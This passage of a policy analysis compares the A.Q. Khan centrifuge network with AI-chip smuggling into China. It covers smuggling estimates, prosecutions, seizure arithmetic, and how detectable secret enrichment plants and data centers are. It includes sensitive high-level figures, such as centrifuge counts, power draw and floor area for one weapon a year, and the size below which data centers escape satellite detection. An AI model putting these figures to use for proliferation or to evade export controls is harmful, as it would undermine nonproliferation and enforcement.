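Iran bought far fewer machines than Libya ordered, but made much better use of them. According to an IAEA report (2006), the network offered Iran a disassembled centrifuge, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines in 1987. Iran later told the IAEA that it had received only drawings, specifications and some parts of two disassembled centrifuges.

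In the mid-1990s, the network sent Iran a larger delivery of about 500 P-1s. Pakistan was replacing its own P-1s with P-2s, so Khan could sell off the old ones. Tahir told the police that Iran had paid about $3 million for two containers of used machines, or about $6,000 each if the containers held all 500. Some of the equipment may have been left over from Libya's abandoned 1991 deal. The IAEA concluded that most of what the network offered Iran in 1993 and delivered over the next three years had originally been a Libyan order, according to *核不拡散ニュース No.0076*, a Japan Atomic Energy Agency newsletter.

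Albright and Hinderstein calculate that 500 P-1s could enrich enough uranium each year for about a quarter of a bomb. At the 0.8 SWU per machine per year that Iran later got from its own version, they would enrich enough for only a tenth of a bomb. The delivery was far too small for a weapons program, but it gave Iranian engineers hundreds of examples of a machine they were learning to build.

In 1996 Iran also received a full set of P-2 drawings. It said it did no work on them until 2002 because its engineers could not understand them, an account the IAEA questioned for years. Even with the simpler P-1, Iran did not test a full cascade until 2006, 19 years after the first drawings arrived.

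Iran added centrifuges much faster after that. Albright (2007) testified that Iran's plans for the spring of 2007 required about one new cascade a week. By 2025 Iran had installed more than 40 times as many centrifuges as the network had delivered.

Much less is known about North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that it received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. By 2006 some American officials believed it might be close to finishing a plant with thousands of centrifuges, but other governments and independent experts doubted this. Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no evidence of a plant had emerged. If North Korea really had the 2,000 centrifuges it claimed at Yongbyon in 2010, the American officials were roughly right about the plant's size, though they may have expected it too soon.

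| Customer | Drawings | Complete machines delivered | Built afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 (1987) and P-2 (1996) | about 500 P-1s | almost 22,000 installed by May 2025 |
| Libya | P-1 and P-2 | 20 P-1s and two P-2s | no complete cascade |
| North Korea | yes, details unknown | a few | 2,000 by November 2010 (official claim) |

Libya tried to buy a finished plant, while Iran and North Korea learned to make centrifuges themselves. Iran made parts in its own workshops, most of which belonged to military industries. Libya depended on foreign suppliers for nearly everything, so it had few alternatives when they failed to deliver.

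### Why ten thousand centrifuges were hard to supply

Khan could fill a small order from Pakistan's surplus, but not an order for 10,000 P-2s, so the network decided to have them made in other countries. Each P-2 has about 100 different parts, so Albright and Hinderstein put the whole order at a million parts. About half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East made the parts, and the IAEA traced equipment and parts to 13 countries.

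Most of the parts were not especially hard to make or buy. The Malaysian factory had a permanent staff of about 30 and worked with 300 tonnes of aluminum that was not subject to export controls. According to the police, its managers believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Investigators showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear experts, who could not say for certain that the parts came from centrifuges.

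Rotors are much harder to make. Wood and colleagues explain that a rotor's maximum speed depends on how strong its material is for its weight, so only a few materials are suitable. The rotor must also stay balanced at very high speed or it will crash. A general engineering company can make a casing without knowing what it is for, but Tradefin failed to make P-2 rotors even though its owner admitted he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant.

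Such orders are also hard to hide because there is very little legitimate trade in enrichment equipment. Normally only states and large corporations buy complete enrichment plants, and they do so with their governments' knowledge. An unknown company that wants thousands of specialized parts has few believable explanations. In the early 2000s, a private contractor developing the P-2 for Iran bought 150 magnets and then tried to buy tens of thousands, but the suppliers canceled the order, whose size may well have alarmed them.

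The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* summarizes a talk in which Albright argued that the network was detected because it overreached. The Libyan order gave investigators more to find. The shipments from Malaysia went on for about nine months, and the CIA penetrated the company that made the parts. The earlier deliveries, of a few machines or a few hundred, all seem to have reached their buyers.

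However, American agencies had already put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000, according to The Washington Times (2004). That was around the time Libya placed its order and at least a year before the Malaysian factory began work on it. The order's size therefore helps explain how the agencies caught a shipment, but probably not why they were watching Khan.

### Two decades of warnings

The seizure came almost 20 years after Khan's first offer to Libya and 16 years after the first delivery to Iran. Albright and Hinderstein report that American and other intelligence agencies had watched him closely since the late 1970s, when he was buying for Pakistan, and that by the early 1990s Western agencies suspected Pakistan of helping Iran. In 1995 the IAEA obtained Iraqi memos about an offer Khan had made to Saddam Hussein's government in 1990. The offer included a bomb design and help with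 enrichment, but Iraq had suspected a trap. By the late 1990s, intelligence agencies also had signs that Khan was selling to North Korea.

The United States and Britain did not decide to shut the network down until early 2003. Before then, American officials often had other priorities in Pakistan and had incomplete knowledge of the network. When they raised the matter, Pakistan denied the accusations, and they would not or could not share enough evidence to change its position. Khan also ran the plant that made uranium for Pakistan's own bombs, so arresting him might have disrupted the country's weapons program. Pakistan detained him in February 2004, after Libya had begun to cooperate. He confessed and received a conditional pardon.

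Britain's Butler Review, an official inquiry into intelligence, called the dismantling of the network a remarkable tribute to the agencies' work, in extracts published by The Independent. Albright and Hinderstein were more struck by how badly export controls and inspections had performed over the previous two decades. The agencies deserve the praise for Libya, where they helped stop the program before it had a working plant. They were much too late for Iran, which had already had centrifuge drawings for 13 years and its 500 machines for about five when the surveillance of Khan began in 2000.

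## How many accelerators have been smuggled

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought AI chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That was about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. Chip smugglers seem to have delivered more than 400,000 accelerators in two years, whereas Khan's network failed to deliver 10,000 centrifuges to Libya.

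The estimate has a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the low end and more than half at the high end. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules still generally allowed when Epoch AI did its work. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, so renting may have given China more computing power than smuggling did.

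### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from evidence of chips reaching buyers in China.

The first estimate adds up allegations of diversion from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, and the largest involves $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, account for almost 90 percent of the total.

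The total may be too high, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing at Megaspeed. On the other hand, most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. The median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of it.

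A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that percentage. Taking the middle of the range for each of the two big cases reduces the total to about 191,000 H100e, and the discount for accuracy reduces it to 153,000. Then

153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, has a median of 530,000. In the simplified version, the estimate falls from 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent to 190,000 at a rate of 80 percent. The full simulation's 90 percent interval is almost the same, at 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

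Nobody can measure the detection rate directly. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling. It also reasons that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. It gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The rate for a given year should rise over time, because cases can take a long time to become public. For example, the Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to a suspected front company long before prosecutors announced charges.

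### Counting dealers

The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can call them. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

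Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which gives roughly 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, since some buyers do without them, and this raises the estimate to about 145,000.

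The 2025 estimate uses a wider range, 20 to 200 dealers, and assumes the largest could be much bigger. From April to July 2025, while the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of better chips, the Financial Times reported. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. A rack of eight B200s cost $420,000 to $490,000, about 50 percent more than the standard price, according to DIGITIMES.

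This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is even wider than the one for diversion because the number of dealers and a typical dealer's sales are both poorly known, and multiplying them compounds the error. Dealers who talk to reporters also have a reason to exaggerate how much they can supply.

Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two methods, with more weight on diversion because indictments include specific quantities. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the errors in the two methods were unrelated. But both methods rely heavily on the same newspapers, and five cases appear on both lists, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

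### Other estimates

CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave a quantity, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for separate cards about 400. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warned that these data were patchy and likely unreliable. Several dealers may have been advertising the same chips.

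*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, took the 2024 estimate from CNAS and projected it into 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Period and unit | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
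| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher than the earlier ones. The gap in estimated computing power is larger, at 54 percent, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried newer chips, including about as many Blackwells as older models in 2025. The indictments and the Financial Times' reporting both support that assumption.

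The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's dealer method. If the assumed sales per dealer are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because the chips are legal to sell in China and importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do. At the prices in the known cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 100,000 to 130,000 chips, or about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e.

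That would mean a fifth to a quarter of the estimated total passed through one country. But some servers may have contained no controlled chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Adding this amount to the known cases would also probably count some servers twice.

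For *Covert Compute* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for individual chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments come to roughly 500 chips, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. The records are good evidence that the chips reach China and that some buyers have military ties, but they help little in estimating the total.

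### Supermicro

The largest criminal case concerns servers from Supermicro. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the three helped sell $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

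The indictment ties only $510 million worth of the servers to particular deliveries to China, in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that is about 16,000 chips. For the rest, the indictment argues that the Southeast Asian company had nowhere to put so many servers and sent most of them on.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The indictment says he lied to a Commerce Department officer about servers that were already in China (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, Chang has not appeared in court, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial is now due in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia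 Chip Case*, 2026).

Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sent the company a second subpoena in April, according to Fortune (2026).

*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that Nvidia responded to the indictment by saying that strict compliance with export law was a priority. The year before, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called such reports "tall tales", according to an op-ed in CyberScoop. A guilty plea in the largest case makes Huang's position very hard to defend, though it does not show that Nvidia knew where the servers were going.

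### Megaspeed

The evidence about Megaspeed is much less certain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI uses the difference of 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, as the upper bound on how many Megaspeed diverted, and zero as the lower bound. The missing chips could instead have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count.

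The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation. As of November 11, 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

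On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it without a license (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule also covers six other companies and cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but doesn't say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). If Megaspeed turned out to have diverted nothing, the known cases would shrink by about 40 percent.

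### Smaller cases

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Other countries have brought cases too.

Singapore prosecutors have charged people who allegedly deceived suppliers about who would receive their servers. *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026) reports new charges in July against four people and four companies over servers that may have contained controlled chips. Prosecutors charged a fifth person on November 13 with 41 offenses involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

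Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August, including a senior manager at Nvidia whom they called the "central figure" in a scheme to sell 130 servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker for illegal exports. At eight chips per server, the case involves about 1,000 chips.

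On October 1 the FBI arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, and an FBI official said the man had sold to the Chinese government. At Supermicro's average price, those servers would hold about 10,000 chips. Two older American cases are much smaller. In *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the department announced charges against four people, and in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, it accused three others of trying to buy chips for shipment through Thailand.

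| Case | Alleged amount | Known legal steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers, United States | about 80,000 chips | one guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | 0 to 50,000 chips | criminal investigation, Entity List |
| Fraud case, Singapore | about 15,600 H100s | five people and four companies charged |
| Server dealer, California | more than $300 million | arrest in October 2026 |
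| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | plea deal |
| Nvidia manager and others, Taiwan | 130 servers | nine people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s | four people charged |

The routes are broadly similar. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes servers that legitimate-looking companies bought, apparently for their own use, and that reached China through Southeast Asia.

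### The forecasts of 2023

In October 2023, two think tanks judged that chip smuggling was still small but could grow. The Center for a New American Security expected larger schemes to follow. In *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy attributed the potential growth to rising Chinese demand and US restrictions on supply.

Both forecasts were right about the direction. The alleged Supermicro scheme began at about the time they appeared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024 but only two thirds more chips, so more than half of the growth in computing power came from the switch to Blackwells.

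American policy probably caused some of the increase. The United States tightened its export rules in October 2023 and cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, giving Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. Epoch AI does not predict whether the growth will continue. Smuggling may have fallen in 2026, because the United States has since allowed some sales to China of chips better than the H20, and prosecutors have disrupted several large smuggling networks.

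### What seizures can achieve

Suppose that a smuggler sends n shipments and that the authorities catch each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them get through is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls quickly as n grows. But the average share of the goods that arrives is 1 − p, however many shipments there are.

If a buyer orders 100,000 chips in 50 shipments of 2,000, and the authorities have a 5 percent chance of catching each shipment, the chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. On average, the authorities catch two or three shipments and 95,000 chips arrive. To receive 100,000, the buyer would need to order only about 5,300 more. A government could therefore announce seizures regularly while nearly all the chips got through.

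Seizures would not hurt the smuggler's profits much either. If chips sell in China for 50 percent above the normal price, the authorities would have to seize a third of them to wipe out the markup. This calculation leaves out freight, bribes and the risk of prison, which is probably a stronger deterrent than seizure.

The result changes if one seizure exposes the whole network and stops all later orders. The average number of orders that arrive is then

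(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

With 50 orders and p at 5 percent, the average is about 17.5 orders, or 35,000 chips. Planning more orders raises the average only slightly, because it can never exceed (1 − p) / p, or 19 orders.

| Orders of 2,000 machines | Chance of at least one seizure | Average arrivals if seizures are isolated | Average arrivals if the first seizure ends the network |
|---|---|---|---|
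| 1 | 5% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 14% | 5,700 | 5,400 |
| 50 | 92% | 95,000 | 35,000 |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 950,000 | 38,000 |

A first weapon needs 590 to 4,900 of Iran's centrifuges, depending on the model, so one to three orders of this size would be enough. If the first seizure ended the network, about 90 percent of those machines would still arrive on average, while a buyer who wants 100,000 chips would receive only about a third of them. An AI program's size therefore makes it much easier to stop than a bomb program, but only if each seizure leads investigators to the rest of the network.

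Investigators rarely stop a network immediately after the first seizure. If it sends ten more orders, the average rises from 35,000 chips to 52,000. Khan's factory had shipped most of its casings before the BBC China was intercepted, and the alleged Supermicro network handled about 80,000 chips, equal to 40 of these orders, before anyone was charged.

A market with many separate smugglers is also harder to shut down. If ten unconnected networks each send five orders, the chance of at least one seizure is still 92 percent, but each seizure ends only one network, and about 86,000 chips arrive. Reporters found dozens of dealers in China, which suggests such a market. But dealers can share a supplier, and two companies dominate the known cases. If those cases are typical, exposing a few large networks would reduce smuggling more than catching many small ones. But they may not be, because large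 schemes are easier to discover.

The 5 percent in this example is only an illustration. Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate cannot replace it, because that rate includes chips that had already arrived when investigators learned about them, and a prosecution does not bring those back. Publicly reported seizures involve far fewer chips. In one case, according to Fortune, the American government is seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s.

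### Large orders in a large market

A hundred thousand chips cost about $3.1 billion at Supermicro's average price, about 30 times what Libya reportedly agreed to pay for its whole enrichment plant. Spending that much leaves bank records, invoices and customs declarations, and researchers with no access to the companies could see the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. Smuggling that many chips also requires people with access to a large supply, each of whom might later testify. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say they found such people inside Supermicro and Nvidia.

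Large orders can also attract attention before delivery. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million purchase of about 2,400 chips, an order large enough that Nvidia required a site inspection. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

However, a smuggler's order is small compared with the legal trade. Nvidia alone is due to make about 6 million AI chips in 2026. An order of 100,000 chips would be less than 2 percent of that, and the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025 would be less than 5 percent. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia expected in October 2025 that orders for its latest chips would be worth $500 billion, 200 times the value of the Supermicro case.

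Chip smugglers have cover that Khan lacked, because thousands of AI chips are a normal purchase for a cloud company, while few legitimate customers need tens of thousands of centrifuge magnets. A purchase may also be legal even when the buyer's ownership raises questions. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This does not establish that any of the chips reached China.

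The largest buyers have less cover. Megaspeed was reportedly the biggest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and the Commerce Department noticed it within about a year of its founding. But Nvidia did not put it on the "no sell" list until June 2025, at least five months after the investigation began. A large order for AI chips could come from a legitimate business, so investigators need time to check it, whereas an unexplained order for centrifuge rotors would be suspicious enough to stop immediately.

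So far, the ease of hiding illegal sales in a mass market seems to have mattered more than the risks of placing large orders. Smugglers needed far more chips than Khan's customers needed centrifuges, and they probably moved several hundred thousand before prosecutors brought the largest case.

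## Detecting an enrichment plant and a data center

A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year would fit in a warehouse and draw less than a megawatt of electricity. The chips for a leading training run draw at least 160 megawatts, so satellites are much better at finding large data centers than centrifuge plants. The world learned of Iran's and North Korea's secret plants mainly through people. However, finding a large data center proves less, because it is usually an ordinary business, while a secret enrichment plant is itself evidence of wrongdoing.

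### Size and power

Iran built Fordow in secret to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch estimates that 3,000 centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square meters) at one square meter per machine, as at Natanz. That is roughly the area of two professional hockey rinks. A plant with 1,000 centrifuges would take up about two and a half basketball courts.

The average power of a plant follows from its separative work:

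average power = SWU per year × electricity per SWU / hours per year

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, centrifuge plants use about 40 to 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the 3,893 SWU for one weapon take 156,000 to 195,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, that averages 18 to 22 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American homes use.

That figure is for modern commercial machines, and older ones need more. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimates that 1,000 of Pakistan's P-2s, which could make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, draw about 200 kilowatts. That is seven to nine times as much electricity per SWU as modern machines use. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical plant uses 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a building where people prepare food. At that rate, 4,900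 IR-1s occupying one square meter each would draw about 780 kilowatts.

Enrichment was once much harder to hide. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers. The plant employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. R. Scott Kemp, one of Wood's co-authors, compared it with a centrifuge plant in a 2014 article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). He wrote that a centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and need only a few engineers and a few dozen technicians. He thought it might cost as little as $20 million.

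The table compares these plants with data centers, assuming one square meter and 160 watts per Iranian centrifuge and one kilowatt per H100.

| Site | Machines | Floor area | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon a year, modern European centrifuges | 39–97 | n/a | about 20 kW |
| One weapon a year, IR-6s | 590 | 590 m² | about 90 kW |
| One weapon a year, IR-1s | 4,900 | 4,900 m² | about 780 kW |
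| Fordow as designed | about 3,000 | 3,000 m² | about 480 kW |
| Training run like Kimi K3's | 4,000–8,000 H100s | n/a | 4–8 MW |
| Mid-sized AI data center | 10,000 H100s | 2,000 m² | 10 MW |
| Leading training run, early 2026 | 160,000–325,000 H100s | n/a | 160–325 MW |

A leading training run therefore draws between about 200 and 16,000 times as much power as a plant for one weapon a year. The difference in floor area is much smaller. A building for 10,000 H100s can be smaller than Fordow, but it gives off about 5,000 watts of heat per square meter, 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant such as Natanz. Diffusion plants, such as the one at Oak Ridge, gave off about 10,000 watts per square meter.

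One kilowatt per H100-equivalent (H100e) roughly matches real sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* lists 43,000 H100e on 36 megawatts, and its *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists 88,000 on 82 megawatts. But newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. The power per H100e would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, so a given amount of computing will be harder to detect each year.

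### How secret enrichment plants became known

Wood and colleagues explain that a centrifuge plant is hard to find from a distance because it can look like any other industrial building and uses too little power to stand out on infrared cameras. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. Instruments can detect the uranium that does escape only within a few kilometers, so they are little help to someone who doesn't already know where to look.

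The public record of discoveries fits this. The construction start dates in the table come mainly from the governments that built the plants.

| Plant | Construction began | Became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002 | an Iranian opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Western intelligence and a letter from Iran |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

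Habib points out that satellite images were not much use until an opposition group identified the site at Natanz. By then Iran had been working on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years. In February 2003 it confirmed that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz.

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in a letter a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced the site publicly. Their intelligence agencies had known about it for some time, so the date of the announcement overstates how long the site stayed hidden from governments. Iran said it began building in the second half of 2007, but satellite images that the IAEA examined afterward showed construction in 2006 and earlier. Outsiders could learn little from those images until someone told them what the tunnels were for.

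Analysts had already identified a reactor construction site at Yongbyon from satellite images when Hecker, the American scientist, visited in November 2010. He describes an excavated pit there of about 40 by 50 meters. The centrifuges were in an existing building, and outsiders learned about them only when his hosts took him inside.

Both Iranian plants became public before they had enriched any uranium, but North Korea's was already complete when it was revealed. The delays of one to three years therefore left other governments time to respond to Iran but not to North Korea.

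We can't tell from these three cases what share of secret plants gets found, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. North Korea is a reason to doubt that the share is high. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) reported that most analysts thought Yongbyon was unlikely to be the country's only centrifuge plant. A common view was that at least half of North Korea's enrichment capacity was elsewhere. If so, North Korea could still have made enough weapon-grade uranium for several bombs a year after closing Yongbyon.

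Iran may find it harder to keep a new plant secret. Iran Watch argues that the June 2025 strikes showed how thoroughly Israeli intelligence had penetrated the nuclear program. But in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, even though Iran had declared it.

### What inspections add

Inspectors at a known site can learn much more than they could from satellite images. When the IAEA went to Natanz after the site was exposed, it found that Iran had failed to report earlier enrichment experiments. It also found documents related to making nuclear weapons, and traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad. Most estimates of Iran's capacity are based on centrifuge counts and production records from the years of inspections that followed.

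IAEA inspections can't physically stop violations, but they are supposed to deter them by catching them early enough for other governments to respond. Wood and colleagues argue that centrifuges leave very little time to respond. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, which operators can flush in less than an hour. They can then feed reactor-grade uranium back through the same cascades and begin making highly enriched uranium within days.

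Timely detection is hardest at large commercial plants. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. If its owner reconfigured one eighth of it, the plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month, or one in less than two days, so a monthly inspection would come far too late. At Natanz under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough for one weapon, which gave inspectors many chances to notice.

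Inspections thus work best at small, declared plants. Inspectors can't visit a secret plant whose location they don't know, but they can help detect it by accounting for uranium and centrifuge parts, since it needs both.

### Finding a data center

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centers of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection quickly becomes much harder below that size.

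The cutoff is based mostly on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies sites as data centers from satellite images. In the sample, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to set a precise limit. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. A training run like Kimi K3's, at 4 to 8 megawatts, falls within this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

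Cooling is also a physical reason to expect a limit at about this size. Data centers of 10 megawatts are usually cooled by cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is unusual. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

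Electricity records have similar limits. Data centers draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But paper mills, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 of these cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts. A plant with 590 IR-6s would draw about 100 kilowatts, which would make it one of millions of similar customers. An enrichment plant for one weapon a year is therefore about as hard to find from its power use as a cluster of 20 to 800 H100s.

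A false alarm rate that sounds low can also make a search impractical. If a program checks a million buildings and wrongly flags one in a thousand, investigators must rule out a thousand buildings. Satellite images are therefore more useful when other evidence has narrowed the search.

Epoch AI starts its search for data centers with news, company statements and earlier databases. According to its *Methodology*, it then looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. If it can't find the site, it uses AI tools to search for documents such as building permits that might give an address. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites Epoch AI has located hold about 3 million advanced AI chips, or 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's figure for the world's computing power in H100-equivalents, so the number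 of physical chips may be different.

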